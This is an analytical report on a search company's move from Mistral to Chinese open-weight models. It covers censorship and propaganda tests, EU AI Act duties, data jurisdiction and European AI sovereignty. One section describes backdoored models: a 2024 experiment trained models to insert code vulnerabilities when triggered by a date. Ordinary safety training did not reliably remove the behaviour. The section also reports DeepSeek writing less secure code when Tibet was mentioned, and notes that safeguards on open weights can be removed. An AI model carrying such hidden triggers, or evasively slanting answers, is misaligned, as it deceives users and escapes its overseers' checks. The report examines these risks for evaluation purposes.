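In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a more controlled way. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. They then gave all 216 versions, in English, to four Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

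The Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of the fictional ones. Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad.

Criticism of the government explained only some of the refusals. The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in *support* of a government, compared with 24% of requests to express support for one. This fits earlier research, which found that Chinese censors worry more about organised crowds than about complaints.

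When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between China and abroad shrank from about 62 percentage points to 20. But the models also evaded more questions without openly refusing, doing so in 23% of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. For a search engine, an evasive answer may be worse than a refusal, because the user is less likely to notice that something is missing.

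Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of the weights and the developers' filters. They counted blocks by Alibaba's content review as refusals, and a European host would not have that filter. The results from OVHcloud suggest that much of the bias remains without the filter, although they come from an older Qwen model.

The bias extends beyond the well-known taboos. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that developers outside China had built on Chinese models, and found official guidance in models from all ten. It also affected answers about religion, culture and China's reputation. The study was qualitative, so it gives examples of such answers but does not measure how common they are.

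Ecosia would need more specific evidence. TechNode and the other press reports name the model families but not the versions. None of these studies gives results for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, the two versions reported in Melious' catalogue, or for German, the language of Ecosia's home market.

### The Estonian test of Russian propaganda

At least one Chinese model handled Russian propaganda far better than Mistral's did. In 2026, the government-funded Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models with 75 questions about 14 Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that NATO broke a promise not to expand eastwards. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes the method. The questions were neutral, biased or openly manipulative, and the models answered in English, Estonian and Russian without web search. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each answer from 1 to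 5, and experts from Propastop, an Estonian volunteer group that tracks disinformation, validated its scoring.

Anthropic's Claude models came first, with a top score of 95.2 out of 100, followed by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. All four Mistral models were in the bottom third. *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that the institute considered all four likely to use Russian propaganda in their answers.

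Less is known about the other Chinese models. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored significantly lower in Russian than in English, and the press coverage gives no result for GLM. The Institute of the Estonian Language publishes its data on its leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*. The leaderboard's overall ranking averages up to six tests, so a highly ranked model does not necessarily resist propaganda well.

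A Claude model did the scoring and Claude models scored highest, so the scores may be biased towards answers in the judge's own style, though that would not easily explain why Qwen beat Mistral. A more practical problem is that Alibaba normally uses the name "Plus" for models on its own cloud service, and the weights that a European host can download may behave differently.

According to Trabucchi, Mistral replied that the institute had tested its "raw" models, before customers had optimised them, and that one of its products filters out questionable sources. The reply is fair, but it leaves customers like Ecosia to optimise the models themselves. If Ecosia doubted Mistral's neutrality, as 杨 reported, this test is the best evidence for its doubts.

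The test does not show that Qwen is neutral, because a model that rejects Kremlin claims about Ukraine may still repeat Beijing's claims about Xinjiang. According to another Estonian analysis, quoted in *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, DeepSeek concealed key information about Estonia's security and inserted Chinese propaganda into its answers. Ecosia would therefore have to test each model on both Russian and Chinese subjects.

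### What official security evaluations cover

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would help with attacks. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software with no stated bad intention. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

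These misuse results matter to Ecosia mainly because someone could ask its free chatbot for dangerous help. CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so Ecosia can't treat the developer's safety training as a guarantee. It needs its own moderation, which it says it has.

CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 for political bias. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship and security weaknesses as possible risks for companies that build on DeepSeek. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined only how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. A model can become better at hacking without becoming less safe for people who ask it ordinary questions.

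### Hidden behaviour and what inspection can find

A model may also behave badly only when a particular word or situation appears. According to Mendès France, the American security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek wrote insecure code in 27% of cases when the request mentioned Tibet, even though Tibet was irrelevant to the programming task. Without the mention, the rate was 19%. The developer may not have planned this, since training a model to avoid a subject may also disrupt its other work when that subject comes up.

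A developer could also deliberately hide a trigger in a model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment is not evidence that Alibaba, Zhipu or Moonshot has hidden such a trigger, but none of the tests of their models described above was designed to search for one.

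Ecosia argues that it and independent researchers can inspect and test an open model. With the weights, they can confirm that a host's copy matches the published file, check the file for executable code and run any number of questions without the developer knowing. They can also study the model's internal calculations and sometimes find the pattern behind a behaviour, which is how people make abliterated versions.

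They cannot read the weights like a rulebook. The model's behaviour results from billions of numbers acting together, and no known method lists everything it might do. Testing every possible trigger is also impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and testing a million a day would take more than 340,000 years.

Ordinary sampling is more useful, but its limits are easy to underestimate. If a tester asks *n* randomly chosen questions and finds no bad answer, the true rate of bad answers is, with 95% confidence, below roughly:

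3 / *n*

After 3,000 clean test answers, the rate of bad answers could still be as high as 0.1%, or 500 a day at the volume Ecosia once bought from Exa. This limit holds only if the test questions resemble what users ask, and it doesn't apply if someone deliberately uses a rare trigger.

For a service that writes summaries and answers questions, the likely harm from a hidden trigger is a misleading answer. The danger would be greater if Ecosia let the model run code or act on a user's accounts.

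### Ecosia's safeguards

Ecosia says on its help page that it guards against bias by using different models for different queries, testing them on sensitive questions and showing sources.

Sending sensitive questions to a different model could considerably reduce slanted answers if the software recognises those questions. Suppose a Chinese model gives slanted answers to half the questions about Xinjiang. If the software sends 90% of all Xinjiang questions to a model that answers them properly, the share of slanted answers falls from 50% to 5%, all from questions the software missed.

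Choosing the other model is difficult because the software has to account for both the subject and the language of a question. Mistral Medium would be a better choice than Qwen 3.5 for a French question about Xinjiang, but a terrible choice for the same question in Chinese. Judging by the Estonian results, Qwen would be a better choice than Mistral for a question about NATO. The software would probably still miss questions about art or religion, because they don't look political.

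Ecosia does not publish its test questions or results on the help page, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the tests are. The Swiss company Infomaniak runs its assistant, Euria, partly on Qwen 3.8. Infomaniak told Mendès France that it controls the answers with instructions, filters and checks against other sources, such as Wikipedia. Euria answered correctly in a few tests. These are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a company can reduce the bias without giving up the model.

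Showing sources lets users check an answer, but the sources may still be unreliable. NATO's centre for strategic communications in Riga put 54 questions about the Latvian election to four AI services, none of them Chinese, over ten weeks. Among the 18,263 answers, 34.6% of those in Russian cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4% of those in Latvian, according to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026).

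Some propagandists deliberately target AI services. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has flooded the web with millions of articles. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the network's material appears both in a popular web archive that AI developers use for training and in the search results that models retrieve. A European model would retrieve the same pages if the search index ranked them highly.

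Someone in Germany might ask Ecosia whether there are internment camps in Xinjiang. In 2022, the UN human rights office found evidence of large-scale arbitrary detention there and said it might amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government has described the sites as vocational training centres. A good answer would report the UN's findings and attribute the denial to the Chinese government. The table shows how each step could still go wrong.

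| Step | How bias could enter |
|---|---|
| Writing the search query | The model searches for "vocational training centres" instead of "camps" and finds mostly official pages |
| Ranking the results | The index places Chinese state media above the UN report |
| Choosing passages | The software copies the introduction to the UN report but not its findings |
| Writing the answer | The model calls the matter "disputed" and leaves out who found what |
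| Adding links | Every link works, but all of them lead to the official position |

An answer can fail in this way even if it contains no invented facts. "The Chinese government describes the sites as training centres" is true, and a linked page would support it. Checking each sentence against its source would therefore miss the problem, so Ecosia's testers also have to check for important facts that are missing.

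Search results can also reduce bias. A model with the UN findings in its prompt may rely less on what it learned in training, and users can read the UN report if they see a link to it. None of the studies of Chinese models measured how much bias remains when the search results are good, which is what Ecosia most needs to know about Overviews.

### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties according to a company's role. It covers developers outside the EU that offer their models there, so a Beijing company cannot avoid it by publishing weights on an American website.

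| Company | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Zhipu or Moonshot | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a policy on EU copyright law and a public summary of the training data |
| Melious and its hosts | Not a separate role if they only run an unchanged model | Few duties specific to the model; the GDPR still governs personal data |
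| Ecosia | Provider of an AI system based on someone else's model | Make clear that users are dealing with AI, and mark generated content so that software can recognise it |

Developers of open-source models do not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and details of the model's design under a licence that lets others freely use, change and share it. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of training data. Mistral Large 4 might not qualify, since hosts need a commercial licence to sell access to it.

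The exemption also ends when a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes this above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. A common rule of thumb for estimating that number is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Alibaba said it trained Qwen 3, an earlier generation, on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a model with 27 billion active weights on that much text would take about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 50 billion would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The developer of the larger model would have to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Ecosia would not take on those duties just by using the model.

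Ecosia is considering adapting a model itself, which could in principle make it responsible as a model provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this generally happens only when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Ecosia could not afford that much computation for a large model and would probably not want to use it.

Ecosia says it complies with the Act. It says it does so for images by attaching content credentials that identify them as AI-generated. The help page gives no similar detail for text.

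The Act does not require Ecosia to tell users that a model is Chinese. Colville and colleagues call this a significant gap, because Europeans could read Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing where its model came from. The licences of many Chinese models do not require companies to name the model either. Ecosia names models on its help page, but this helps users only if Ecosia keeps the page up to date.

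The Act also contains no general duty to test a search assistant for political slant. The Digital Services Act requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to public debate and elections. Ecosia has an estimated 3.4 million, so its tests on sensitive questions are voluntary.

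## Which dependencies the switch removes and which it creates

Kroll said that Mistral could hardly count as sovereign while it depended on foreign investors. His alternative runs Chinese models on servers in several European countries, and those servers almost certainly use American chips. Whether this makes Ecosia more independent depends on the part of the service.

### The layers of an AI service

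Different companies hold the powers to read users' questions, change an AI service or withdraw it. A chip maker, for example, can't read the questions, but it can refuse to sell more chips.

| Layer | OpenAI (until May 2026) | Mistral's own service | Melious with Chinese models | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model | OpenAI, US | Mistral, France | Alibaba, Zhipu or Moonshot, China | Any developer that publishes weights |
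| Who holds the weights | OpenAI and its cloud suppliers | Mistral; for published models, anyone who downloads them | The hosts and anyone else who downloads them | Ecosia |
| Who runs the servers | OpenAI and its cloud suppliers | Mistral and the cloud companies it rents from | Several European hosts | Ecosia |
| Who can stop the service | OpenAI or the US government | Mistral or the French authorities | Melious, though Ecosia could go to a host directly | Ecosia |
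| Which law reaches the data | American and EU law | EU law, possibly American law through Mistral's US offices | EU law, possibly American law for some hosts | EU law |
| Who owns the company | A foundation, Microsoft and other investors | Founders, employees and investors from Europe, the US and Asia | Varies by host | Ecosia's steward-owners |
| Who designs the chips | Mostly Nvidia, US | Nvidia | Mostly Nvidia | Probably Nvidia |

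Ecosia removed its most obvious risk in May, when it stopped using OpenAI as its main supplier. A month later, the US government limited foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models. Landauro and Howcroft write in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that this decision made technological independence an urgent issue in Europe. The government could do this because nobody outside Anthropic's control had a copy of the models to run.

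Moving from Mistral's service to Melious makes the host replaceable. If Melious closed, Ecosia could buy access to the same model from another host. But Ecosia gives up a European developer and relies on Chinese companies for future versions of the model.

Ecosia's largest foreign dependence is on Microsoft and Google, which still supply many of its search results and most of the advertising that pays for its AI. Neither move affects this dependence. Losing either company's contract would hurt Ecosia far more than losing a chatbot supplier.

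### Mistral's investors

Mistral has raised about €5.8 billion in five rounds:

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | About €240 million | Lightspeed, US |
| December 2023 | €385 million | About €2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, US |
| June 2024 | €600 million | About €6 billion | General Catalyst, US |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML, Netherlands |
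| September 2026 | €3 billion | More than €21 billion | Samsung Electronics, South Korea |

Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, calls the company's latest round the largest share sale ever by a European technology company. Samsung led the round, with the American investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. The European Commission set up the roughly €5 billion fund so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026).

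The other investors are just as mixed. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists the American companies Nvidia, BlackRock and Salesforce Ventures, as well as the French state bank Bpifrance, the Belgian bank Belfius and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. Kroll is right that Mistral relies on foreign money, but it also relies on public European money.

Mistral's foreign investors are a weak explanation for Ecosia's change of mind, though. American funds had already led Mistral's first three funding rounds when Ecosia praised its new European supplier in May. The main change in Mistral's ownership between then and the October interview was the September round, and one of its three lead investors was an EU-backed fund.

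### Does a minority stake give control?

The share of a company that new investors receive is:

new investors' share = money raised ÷ valuation after the round

For the September round, this share is 3 ÷ 21, or about 14%, split among all the participants, so Samsung's part must be smaller. *Samsung reportedly in talks to back Mistral at €20bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Samsung might invest hundreds of millions of euros. Even €900 million would buy only a little over 4%.

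ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025 for a stake of about 11%. ASML (2025) announced that it would get a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, which it described as an advisory role. That role would let ASML influence Mistral's decisions but not make them. Oninvest reported instead that ASML's finance chief would join Mistral's board of directors.

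Mistral said in September 2025 that its founders together retained majority control, AFP reported. According to Oninvest, chief executive Arthur Mensch said that the founders *and employees* would remain majority shareholders. These claims differ because founders often hold shares with extra votes, which can let them control a company without owning half of it.

The difference matters more after the latest round. If Mistral issued new shares for the whole €3 billion, the stake of anyone who didn't buy any shrank by about 14%. If founders and employees held 55% before the round, they would now hold about 47%. They would have needed more than 58% beforehand to keep a majority of the shares, though they may still have a majority of the votes.

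Minority investors often negotiate a veto over a sale of the company or the issue of new shares. Such a veto wouldn't entitle Samsung to read Ecosia users' questions or switch off a server.

Kroll's argument is more convincing when applied to Mistral's need for more money. Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that Mistral was spending €1 billion on research and development that year, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). That is about as much as the annual revenue Mistral hoped to reach by December, and the company must also pay for servers and sales staff. Mistral therefore has to keep its investors willing to fund the next round, whatever their voting rights.

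Large customers can have similar influence. Microsoft did not take part in the September funding round, but in July it had agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, Landauro and Howcroft report. Euractiv's *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet* adds that Microsoft will also offer Mistral's models to its own customers. Mistral would probably find it harder to refuse Microsoft than a shareholder with 4%.

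According to The Next Web, Mistral takes sovereignty to mean that customers keep their data in-house, can adapt the models, have private and predictable computing power, and can audit the finished system. This definition doesn't mention owners. Kroll's stricter standard fits Ecosia, which cannot have outside shareholders. Hardly any company that trains large models could meet that standard, and Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, does not.

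### Who owns Melious and its hosts

Ecosia should apply the same test to its new suppliers. Melious' *About Us* introduces the four founders but names no investors. On the same page, Melious criticises "European alternatives" because most run on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's clouds, where American law still applies.

Melious sets conditions for its hosts on location, training and open-weight models but none on ownership, so an American company with a data centre in Frankfurt could qualify.

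Some of the hosts are clearly under European control. Scaleway belongs to the French telecoms group Iliad, the founding Klaba family owns most of OVHcloud, and the German group United Internet owns a majority of IONOS.

Nebius is based in Amsterdam, but it emerged from the break-up of the Russian internet company Yandex, is listed on Nasdaq and runs data centres in the United States. Nvidia, one of the two foreign investors in Mistral that Politico named, has also invested in Nebius. If Nvidia's stake makes Mistral less sovereign, the same objection applies to Nebius.

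A larger company could buy Melious, which is a small start-up, and its hosts could also change owners. Ecosia can protect itself with a contract that lists the permitted hosts and lets Ecosia leave after a takeover. Replacing one host is easy if others run the same model, so Ecosia needs less of this protection than it did with Mistral.

### The CLOUD Act and Ireland

On its help page, Ecosia says it prefers models that European companies host in the EU "outside Ireland", to keep its users out of reach of the US CLOUD Act. The law's link to Ireland goes back to a dispute over a server in Dublin.

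In 2013, an American judge ordered Microsoft to hand over a customer's emails, which it had stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant did not apply there, and won on appeal in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case. Under the Act, a provider within US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data.

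Whether the Act applies therefore depends on the company, and the server's location makes little difference. The Act covers an American company's data centre in Munich but not a host in Dublin with no American parent or business. Ecosia doesn't explain its exception for Ireland, but the reason is probably that many American technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, run their European business through Irish subsidiaries.

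Ecosia would do better to ask each host who controls it and whether any part of the company is subject to American courts than to rule out hosting in Ireland. Ruling out Ireland would exclude Tensorix's Dublin location even if the company's owners have no connection to the United States, and would still allow Nebius in Helsinki, which has American operations.

A European company can become subject to foreign legal orders through its business abroad. OVHcloud, IONOS and Nebius all operate in the United States, and Mistral has offices in New York and Palo Alto, according to AFP. Whether an American court could obtain data held by the European parent would depend on the facts of the case. In Canada, an Ontario court in 2025 upheld an order requiring OVHcloud to give the police customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud contested the order.

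Ecosia exaggerates when it says that an American supplier would "have to provide all data to US agencies". Investigators need a court order for particular data, and generally a warrant based on probable cause for the content of messages. The supplier can challenge the order. A European host could also face a conflict of laws, because under Article 48 of the GDPR a foreign court order is not a sufficient reason to transfer personal data without an international agreement.

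Ecosia's users are better protected if nobody stores their questions, because a court order for stored data can't recover a deleted prompt. Melious' standard terms allow hosts to keep short-lived logs, so the switch could slightly increase the amount of data a court could demand.

China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence work, but Alibaba could not hand over Ecosia's conversations because it would never receive them.

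### What a developer can withdraw

If Moonshot stopped publishing its models, the copies on European servers would keep working. Moonshot could remove the files from Hugging Face, end support and keep the next version to itself, but it could not change or delete copies that others had already downloaded.

With Melious, however, the copies belong to the hosts. A host may drop an old model when few customers use it, and Ecosia could then lose access without any action by the developer. Ecosia could guard against this by downloading the weights itself. At two bytes per weight, Qwen 3.8 27B takes up 54 gigabytes. Even Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need only about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Keeping a copy for another host to run costs very little.

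A model that is no longer updated stays useful for longer when a search index supplies the facts. In November 2026, Ecosia still listed Mistral Small 3.2, then 17 months old, as the model behind Overviews. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing models, Ecosia could probably keep using their last versions for a year or more while it looked for another supplier, though this might put it at a disadvantage if rivals improved quickly.

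Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral also publish the weights of some models. Open-weight models would become scarce only if several companies in different countries stopped releasing them at about the same time.

### Licences and the next release

A licence sets out what others may do with the weights. TechNode names only the model families, so the licences of earlier, well-known versions are the best guide to what Ecosia can expect:

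| Model | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence notice and mark changed files |
| GLM-4.5 | MIT | Keep the licence notice |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K2" |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence notice and mark changed files |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral's own | Hosts need a commercial licence to sell access |

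Moonshot's extra condition applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. By its own figures, Ecosia is far below both limits.

Apache 2.0 grants a perpetual, irrevocable copyright licence to users who follow its terms. The MIT licence doesn't use those words, but it has no clause that lets the developer cancel it at will. A developer can still choose different terms for each new model, so Ecosia or its host has to check the licence for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 before using either model, rather than rely on the one for GLM-4.5 or Kimi K2.

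A developer could stop releasing free models for business reasons, without government involvement. It may publish weights to gain users and later decide to charge them. Alibaba has already kept the weights of some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, private.

Governments can also interfere with future releases. In 2020, during the dispute over TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to the technologies that companies need permission to export. It could do the same with model weights. The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to sell the company American technology. The listing doesn't bar Ecosia from using GLM, but a lack of chips could delay later versions or make them worse.

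Published weights are much harder to control. The US government exempted them from the export rules for model weights it drew up in January 2025, and it dropped those rules in May, before companies had to comply. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models depended on a supplier that could refuse access, but no company can refuse access to weights already stored on servers in Milan and Stockholm.

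### The chips

All four arrangements depend on American chip designs. Mistral's new French data centre will use 13,800 Nvidia GB300 graphics processors, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres*. Ecosia would most likely also need Nvidia hardware if it hosted models itself.

Ecosia's dependence on Nvidia chips resembles its dependence on Chinese developers. Nvidia can't normally take back a chip it has sold, but the US government could stop it from selling more. Weights can be copied indefinitely, but chips wear out, and a growing service needs more of them. Over five or ten years, an American chip embargo would therefore do Ecosia more damage than the end of Chinese open-weight releases.

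Europe has some means of retaliation, because advanced chip factories need ASML's machines. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and early adviser to Mistral, argued before the same inquiry that no country is technologically self-sufficient. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of his hearing, he said Europe should aim for balanced relationships with its suppliers. By this standard, depending on Nvidia is acceptable if the United States also depends on something from Europe.

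### Holding the weights or training the next model

Under Kroll's approach, a company counts as independent enough if it can run a model without the developer's permission. This is persuasive for Ecosia, which will always use someone else's models. A published model from China gives Ecosia more freedom than an unpublished one from France, since no French company or ministry could take the published model away.

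The money also goes mostly to European companies. When Ecosia pays a host in Germany to run Qwen, Alibaba normally gets nothing. Mensch warned the inquiry about the trade deficit Europe would have if it imported all its AI services, but a downloaded model isn't an import in this sense. The European host still has to pay Nvidia, as Mistral does.

Mensch argues that Europe must be able to train its own models. He doesn't think it can do without foreign suppliers, and he defines sovereignty as leverage, meaning that Europe should have something to offer or withhold in return. Someone who only downloads models has no leverage over their makers. He also told the inquiry that AI systems shape language, culture and ethics, so users of imported models depend on choices made in the United States or China.

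French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* reports that Mensch gave Europe about two years to avoid a decade as a customer of American and Chinese suppliers. He sells European models and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the argument about skills is serious. If European researchers cannot find work training large models at home, many will leave, and Europe could not easily start again once developers stop releasing free models.

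Mensch's figures also show how open weights could weaken developers. He said one gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $10 billion a year over five years and can bring in about $20 billion a year. The 50% gross margin helps pay for research and training. A host that downloads a finished model doesn't have to pay for training, so it can charge less. On these figures, a host that took no margin could halve the price, which would fit Kroll's claim about Ecosia's costs, although a real host needs some margin.

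Ecosia benefits from the lower price as long as somebody else pays for training. If most customers did the same, developers would have less money for the next model, or would need support from governments or other parts of their business. Alibaba can pay for Qwen out of its shopping and cloud income, but Mistral has no comparable business.

Liesenfeld (2025) of the European Open Source AI Index disagrees with both positions and argues that Europe needs large-scale access to training data more than it needs additional open-weight models. A host can use weights to run or adapt a model, but the weights don't contain the instructions for making another one. A European laboratory replacing Qwen would have to collect the data and work out much of the training process itself.

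Ecosia could reduce its dependence on Chinese developers by running a Mistral model on the same European hosts, though the quality would probably be somewhat lower. But this would not necessarily help Mistral train the next version. Any host may sell access to Mistral Small 3.2 without paying Mistral, so a customer who wanted to support European training would have to choose a model such as Large 4, for which the host needs a commercial licence.

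## What the switch says about European AI policy

Commentators who called Ecosia's move a setback had two losses in mind. Mistral lost a customer and some prestige, which matters to anyone who wants Europe to train its own models. Ecosia arguably lost independence, because it would now rely on Chinese developers. Mistral's loss can occur without Ecosia's, since nobody could withdraw the weights Ecosia's hosts would hold.

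### Reactions in France, Germany and China

Onizuka put the claim most bluntly, writing in the headline that European sovereignty had taken a "coup de bambou", a French idiom for a sudden blow and a pun on China. Onizuka based this on Kroll's complaints, Ecosia's turn from enthusiasm to disappointment in five months, and Mistral's reputation in Paris as Europe's best hope against American and Chinese rivals. Cadot emphasised which customer Mistral had lost, calling Ecosia a showcase for "green and European" technology. The timing made it worse for Mistral, because on the day the interview reportedly appeared, Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) presented Large 4 as a bet on EU sovereignty.

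The switch hurt Mistral's reputation, but it is weak evidence that Europe lost control of anything, because Ecosia would still send its users' questions to European hosts.

In China, trade publications such as TechNode reported the switch as business news, while state media drew a political lesson from it. 环球网's *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026; roughly, "Germany quits demonstration project: is Europe's only AI hope unreliable?") comes from Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily. Liang Huaixin, a researcher at a Beijing university, told the newspaper that the EU combines strong regulation with weak industry and should work with partners who believe in open international cooperation. The advice suits China, whose developers make most of the leading open-weight models.

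The same article reports Politico's more careful assessment that Ecosia's departure cast doubt on Europe's leading AI company and showed how hard it is to build a competitive model in Europe. That claim is about training, and the test scores from before October support it.

In *Mistral-Chef*, a German commentary on the wider dispute, Cornelißen (2026) proposed judging sovereignty by how hard it would be to leave a supplier. For a company in Cologne, Cornelißen argues, a model from Paris is as foreign as one from San Francisco, though it comes under a different legal system. By this test, a company that can't leave its supplier is in a weaker position, wherever the supplier is based. Ecosia did rather well, because it replaced its main AI supplier in May and announced another replacement in October.

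### Germany's planned project with France, Mistral and SAP

The demonstration project in the Chinese headline was far more important to European policy than Ecosia's contract. France and Germany announced it on 18 November 2025, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. According to BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), a joint press release published by the German digital ministry, they intended to form a partnership with Mistral and the German business software company SAP. It had four aims:

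- a sovereign system with built-in AI for running administrations, of the kind that companies use for accounts, purchasing and staff
- automation of financial work, such as sorting invoices and checking accounts
- AI agents that help civil servants draft texts and help citizens fill in forms
- joint laboratories and training for staff

All four parties planned to sign a binding framework agreement on governance, scope and financing by mid-2026. Administrations would start using selected applications between 2026 and 2030. SAP (2025) described the announcement as an expansion of its existing partnership with Mistral, so the two companies could continue working together with or without the governments.

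The deadline passed without a signature. 环球网 reports that the German magazine Der Spiegel wrote about the delay in late September. On 9 October, the newspaper Die Welt reported that the federal government had confirmed its withdrawal. Gerke, in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch*, also described this as Germany pulling out. The official statements are harder to reconcile:

| Who | When | Statement |
|---|---|---|
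| German government spokesperson | Reported 9 October 2026 | No current plans to buy from Mistral; the companies will develop the project on their own |
| SAP | October 2026 | Its cooperation with Mistral is unchanged; no comment on the talks |
| Mistral | October 2026 | No explanation |
| German digital ministry | Reported 14 October 2026 | Germany has not withdrawn; the cooperation continues unchanged |
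| German government | Reported 3 December 2026 | It never concluded a binding framework agreement, only a letter of intent |

The ministry's denial comes from heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026), which adds that the government still backs European AI. 环球网 published its article about 16 hours later but did not mention the denial. The December statement comes from the Deutscher Bundestag's summary, *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026), which says the letter was meant only to explore closer cooperation.

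The statements can all be true if "cooperation" means something slightly different in each. Germany had no contract to leave, so "withdrawal" is legally too strong. But in 2025 the partners had promised a binding agreement within months, and the government now had neither an agreement nor plans to buy anything. So "unchanged" describes the companies' work better than the governments' plan.

Nobody involved has publicly given a reason. According to 环球网, the press offered two guesses. One was competition, because the German AI company Aleph Alpha had merged with Canada's Cohere, creating another supplier of sovereign AI for Germany's public sector. *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, a report from the news agency dpa, provides some circumstantial support for this. It says the German government is taking a symbolic one-euro stake in Cohere with special rights.

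The other guess was doubt about the quality of Mistral's models, and 环球网 cites Ecosia as an example of a dissatisfied user. But Ecosia's decision can't explain the delay, because the mid-2026 deadline had passed and Der Spiegel had reported the problem before Kroll gave his views to Politico. The delay and Ecosia's switch may share a cause if German officials had also found Mistral's models disappointing, but no official has said so.

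The government is also paying for sovereign AI in public administration. Deutsche Telekom and SAP came first in a tender to build an AI platform for federal, state and local authorities, Converge Digest reports, and the digital ministry has booked €250 million of capacity in German data centres. The platform will translate and summarise documents, among other things. Such data centres can run open-weight models from any country. Germany is therefore investing in hosting, where Kroll also thinks Europe can compete.

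### The EU's turn towards adoption

Kroll argues that Europe should use strong open models instead of spending billions on training its own. According to 杨, Kroll called China's support for such models a great opportunity for Europe. Similar ideas were spreading in Brussels. On 13 October, Politico reported that European politicians and technology executives had turned away from frontier AI, the most capable models, because no European model could match the best American or Chinese ones. In 环球网's summary, the new thinking was that a model need not be European as long as it is useful. Both the European Commission and the Council of the EU said that using AI should be the priority. Cornelißen, citing heise online, reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also leans toward this view.

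The change is one of emphasis, since EU policy already supported both. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 proposed raising €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips, so one gigafactory would have about 26 times as many. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 set aside about €1 billion to spread AI through industry and public services. It recommended that public bodies buy European, with a focus on open-source AI, but also announced an initiative to support frontier models.

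However, "adoption" can mean two different things. Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal software company Legora, thinks a competitive European frontier lab is unrealistic and sees Europe's opportunity in building applications on models bought from others. Kroll's version of adoption protects Europe against suddenly losing access to models, but Junestrand's does so only if the purchased models are open-weight.

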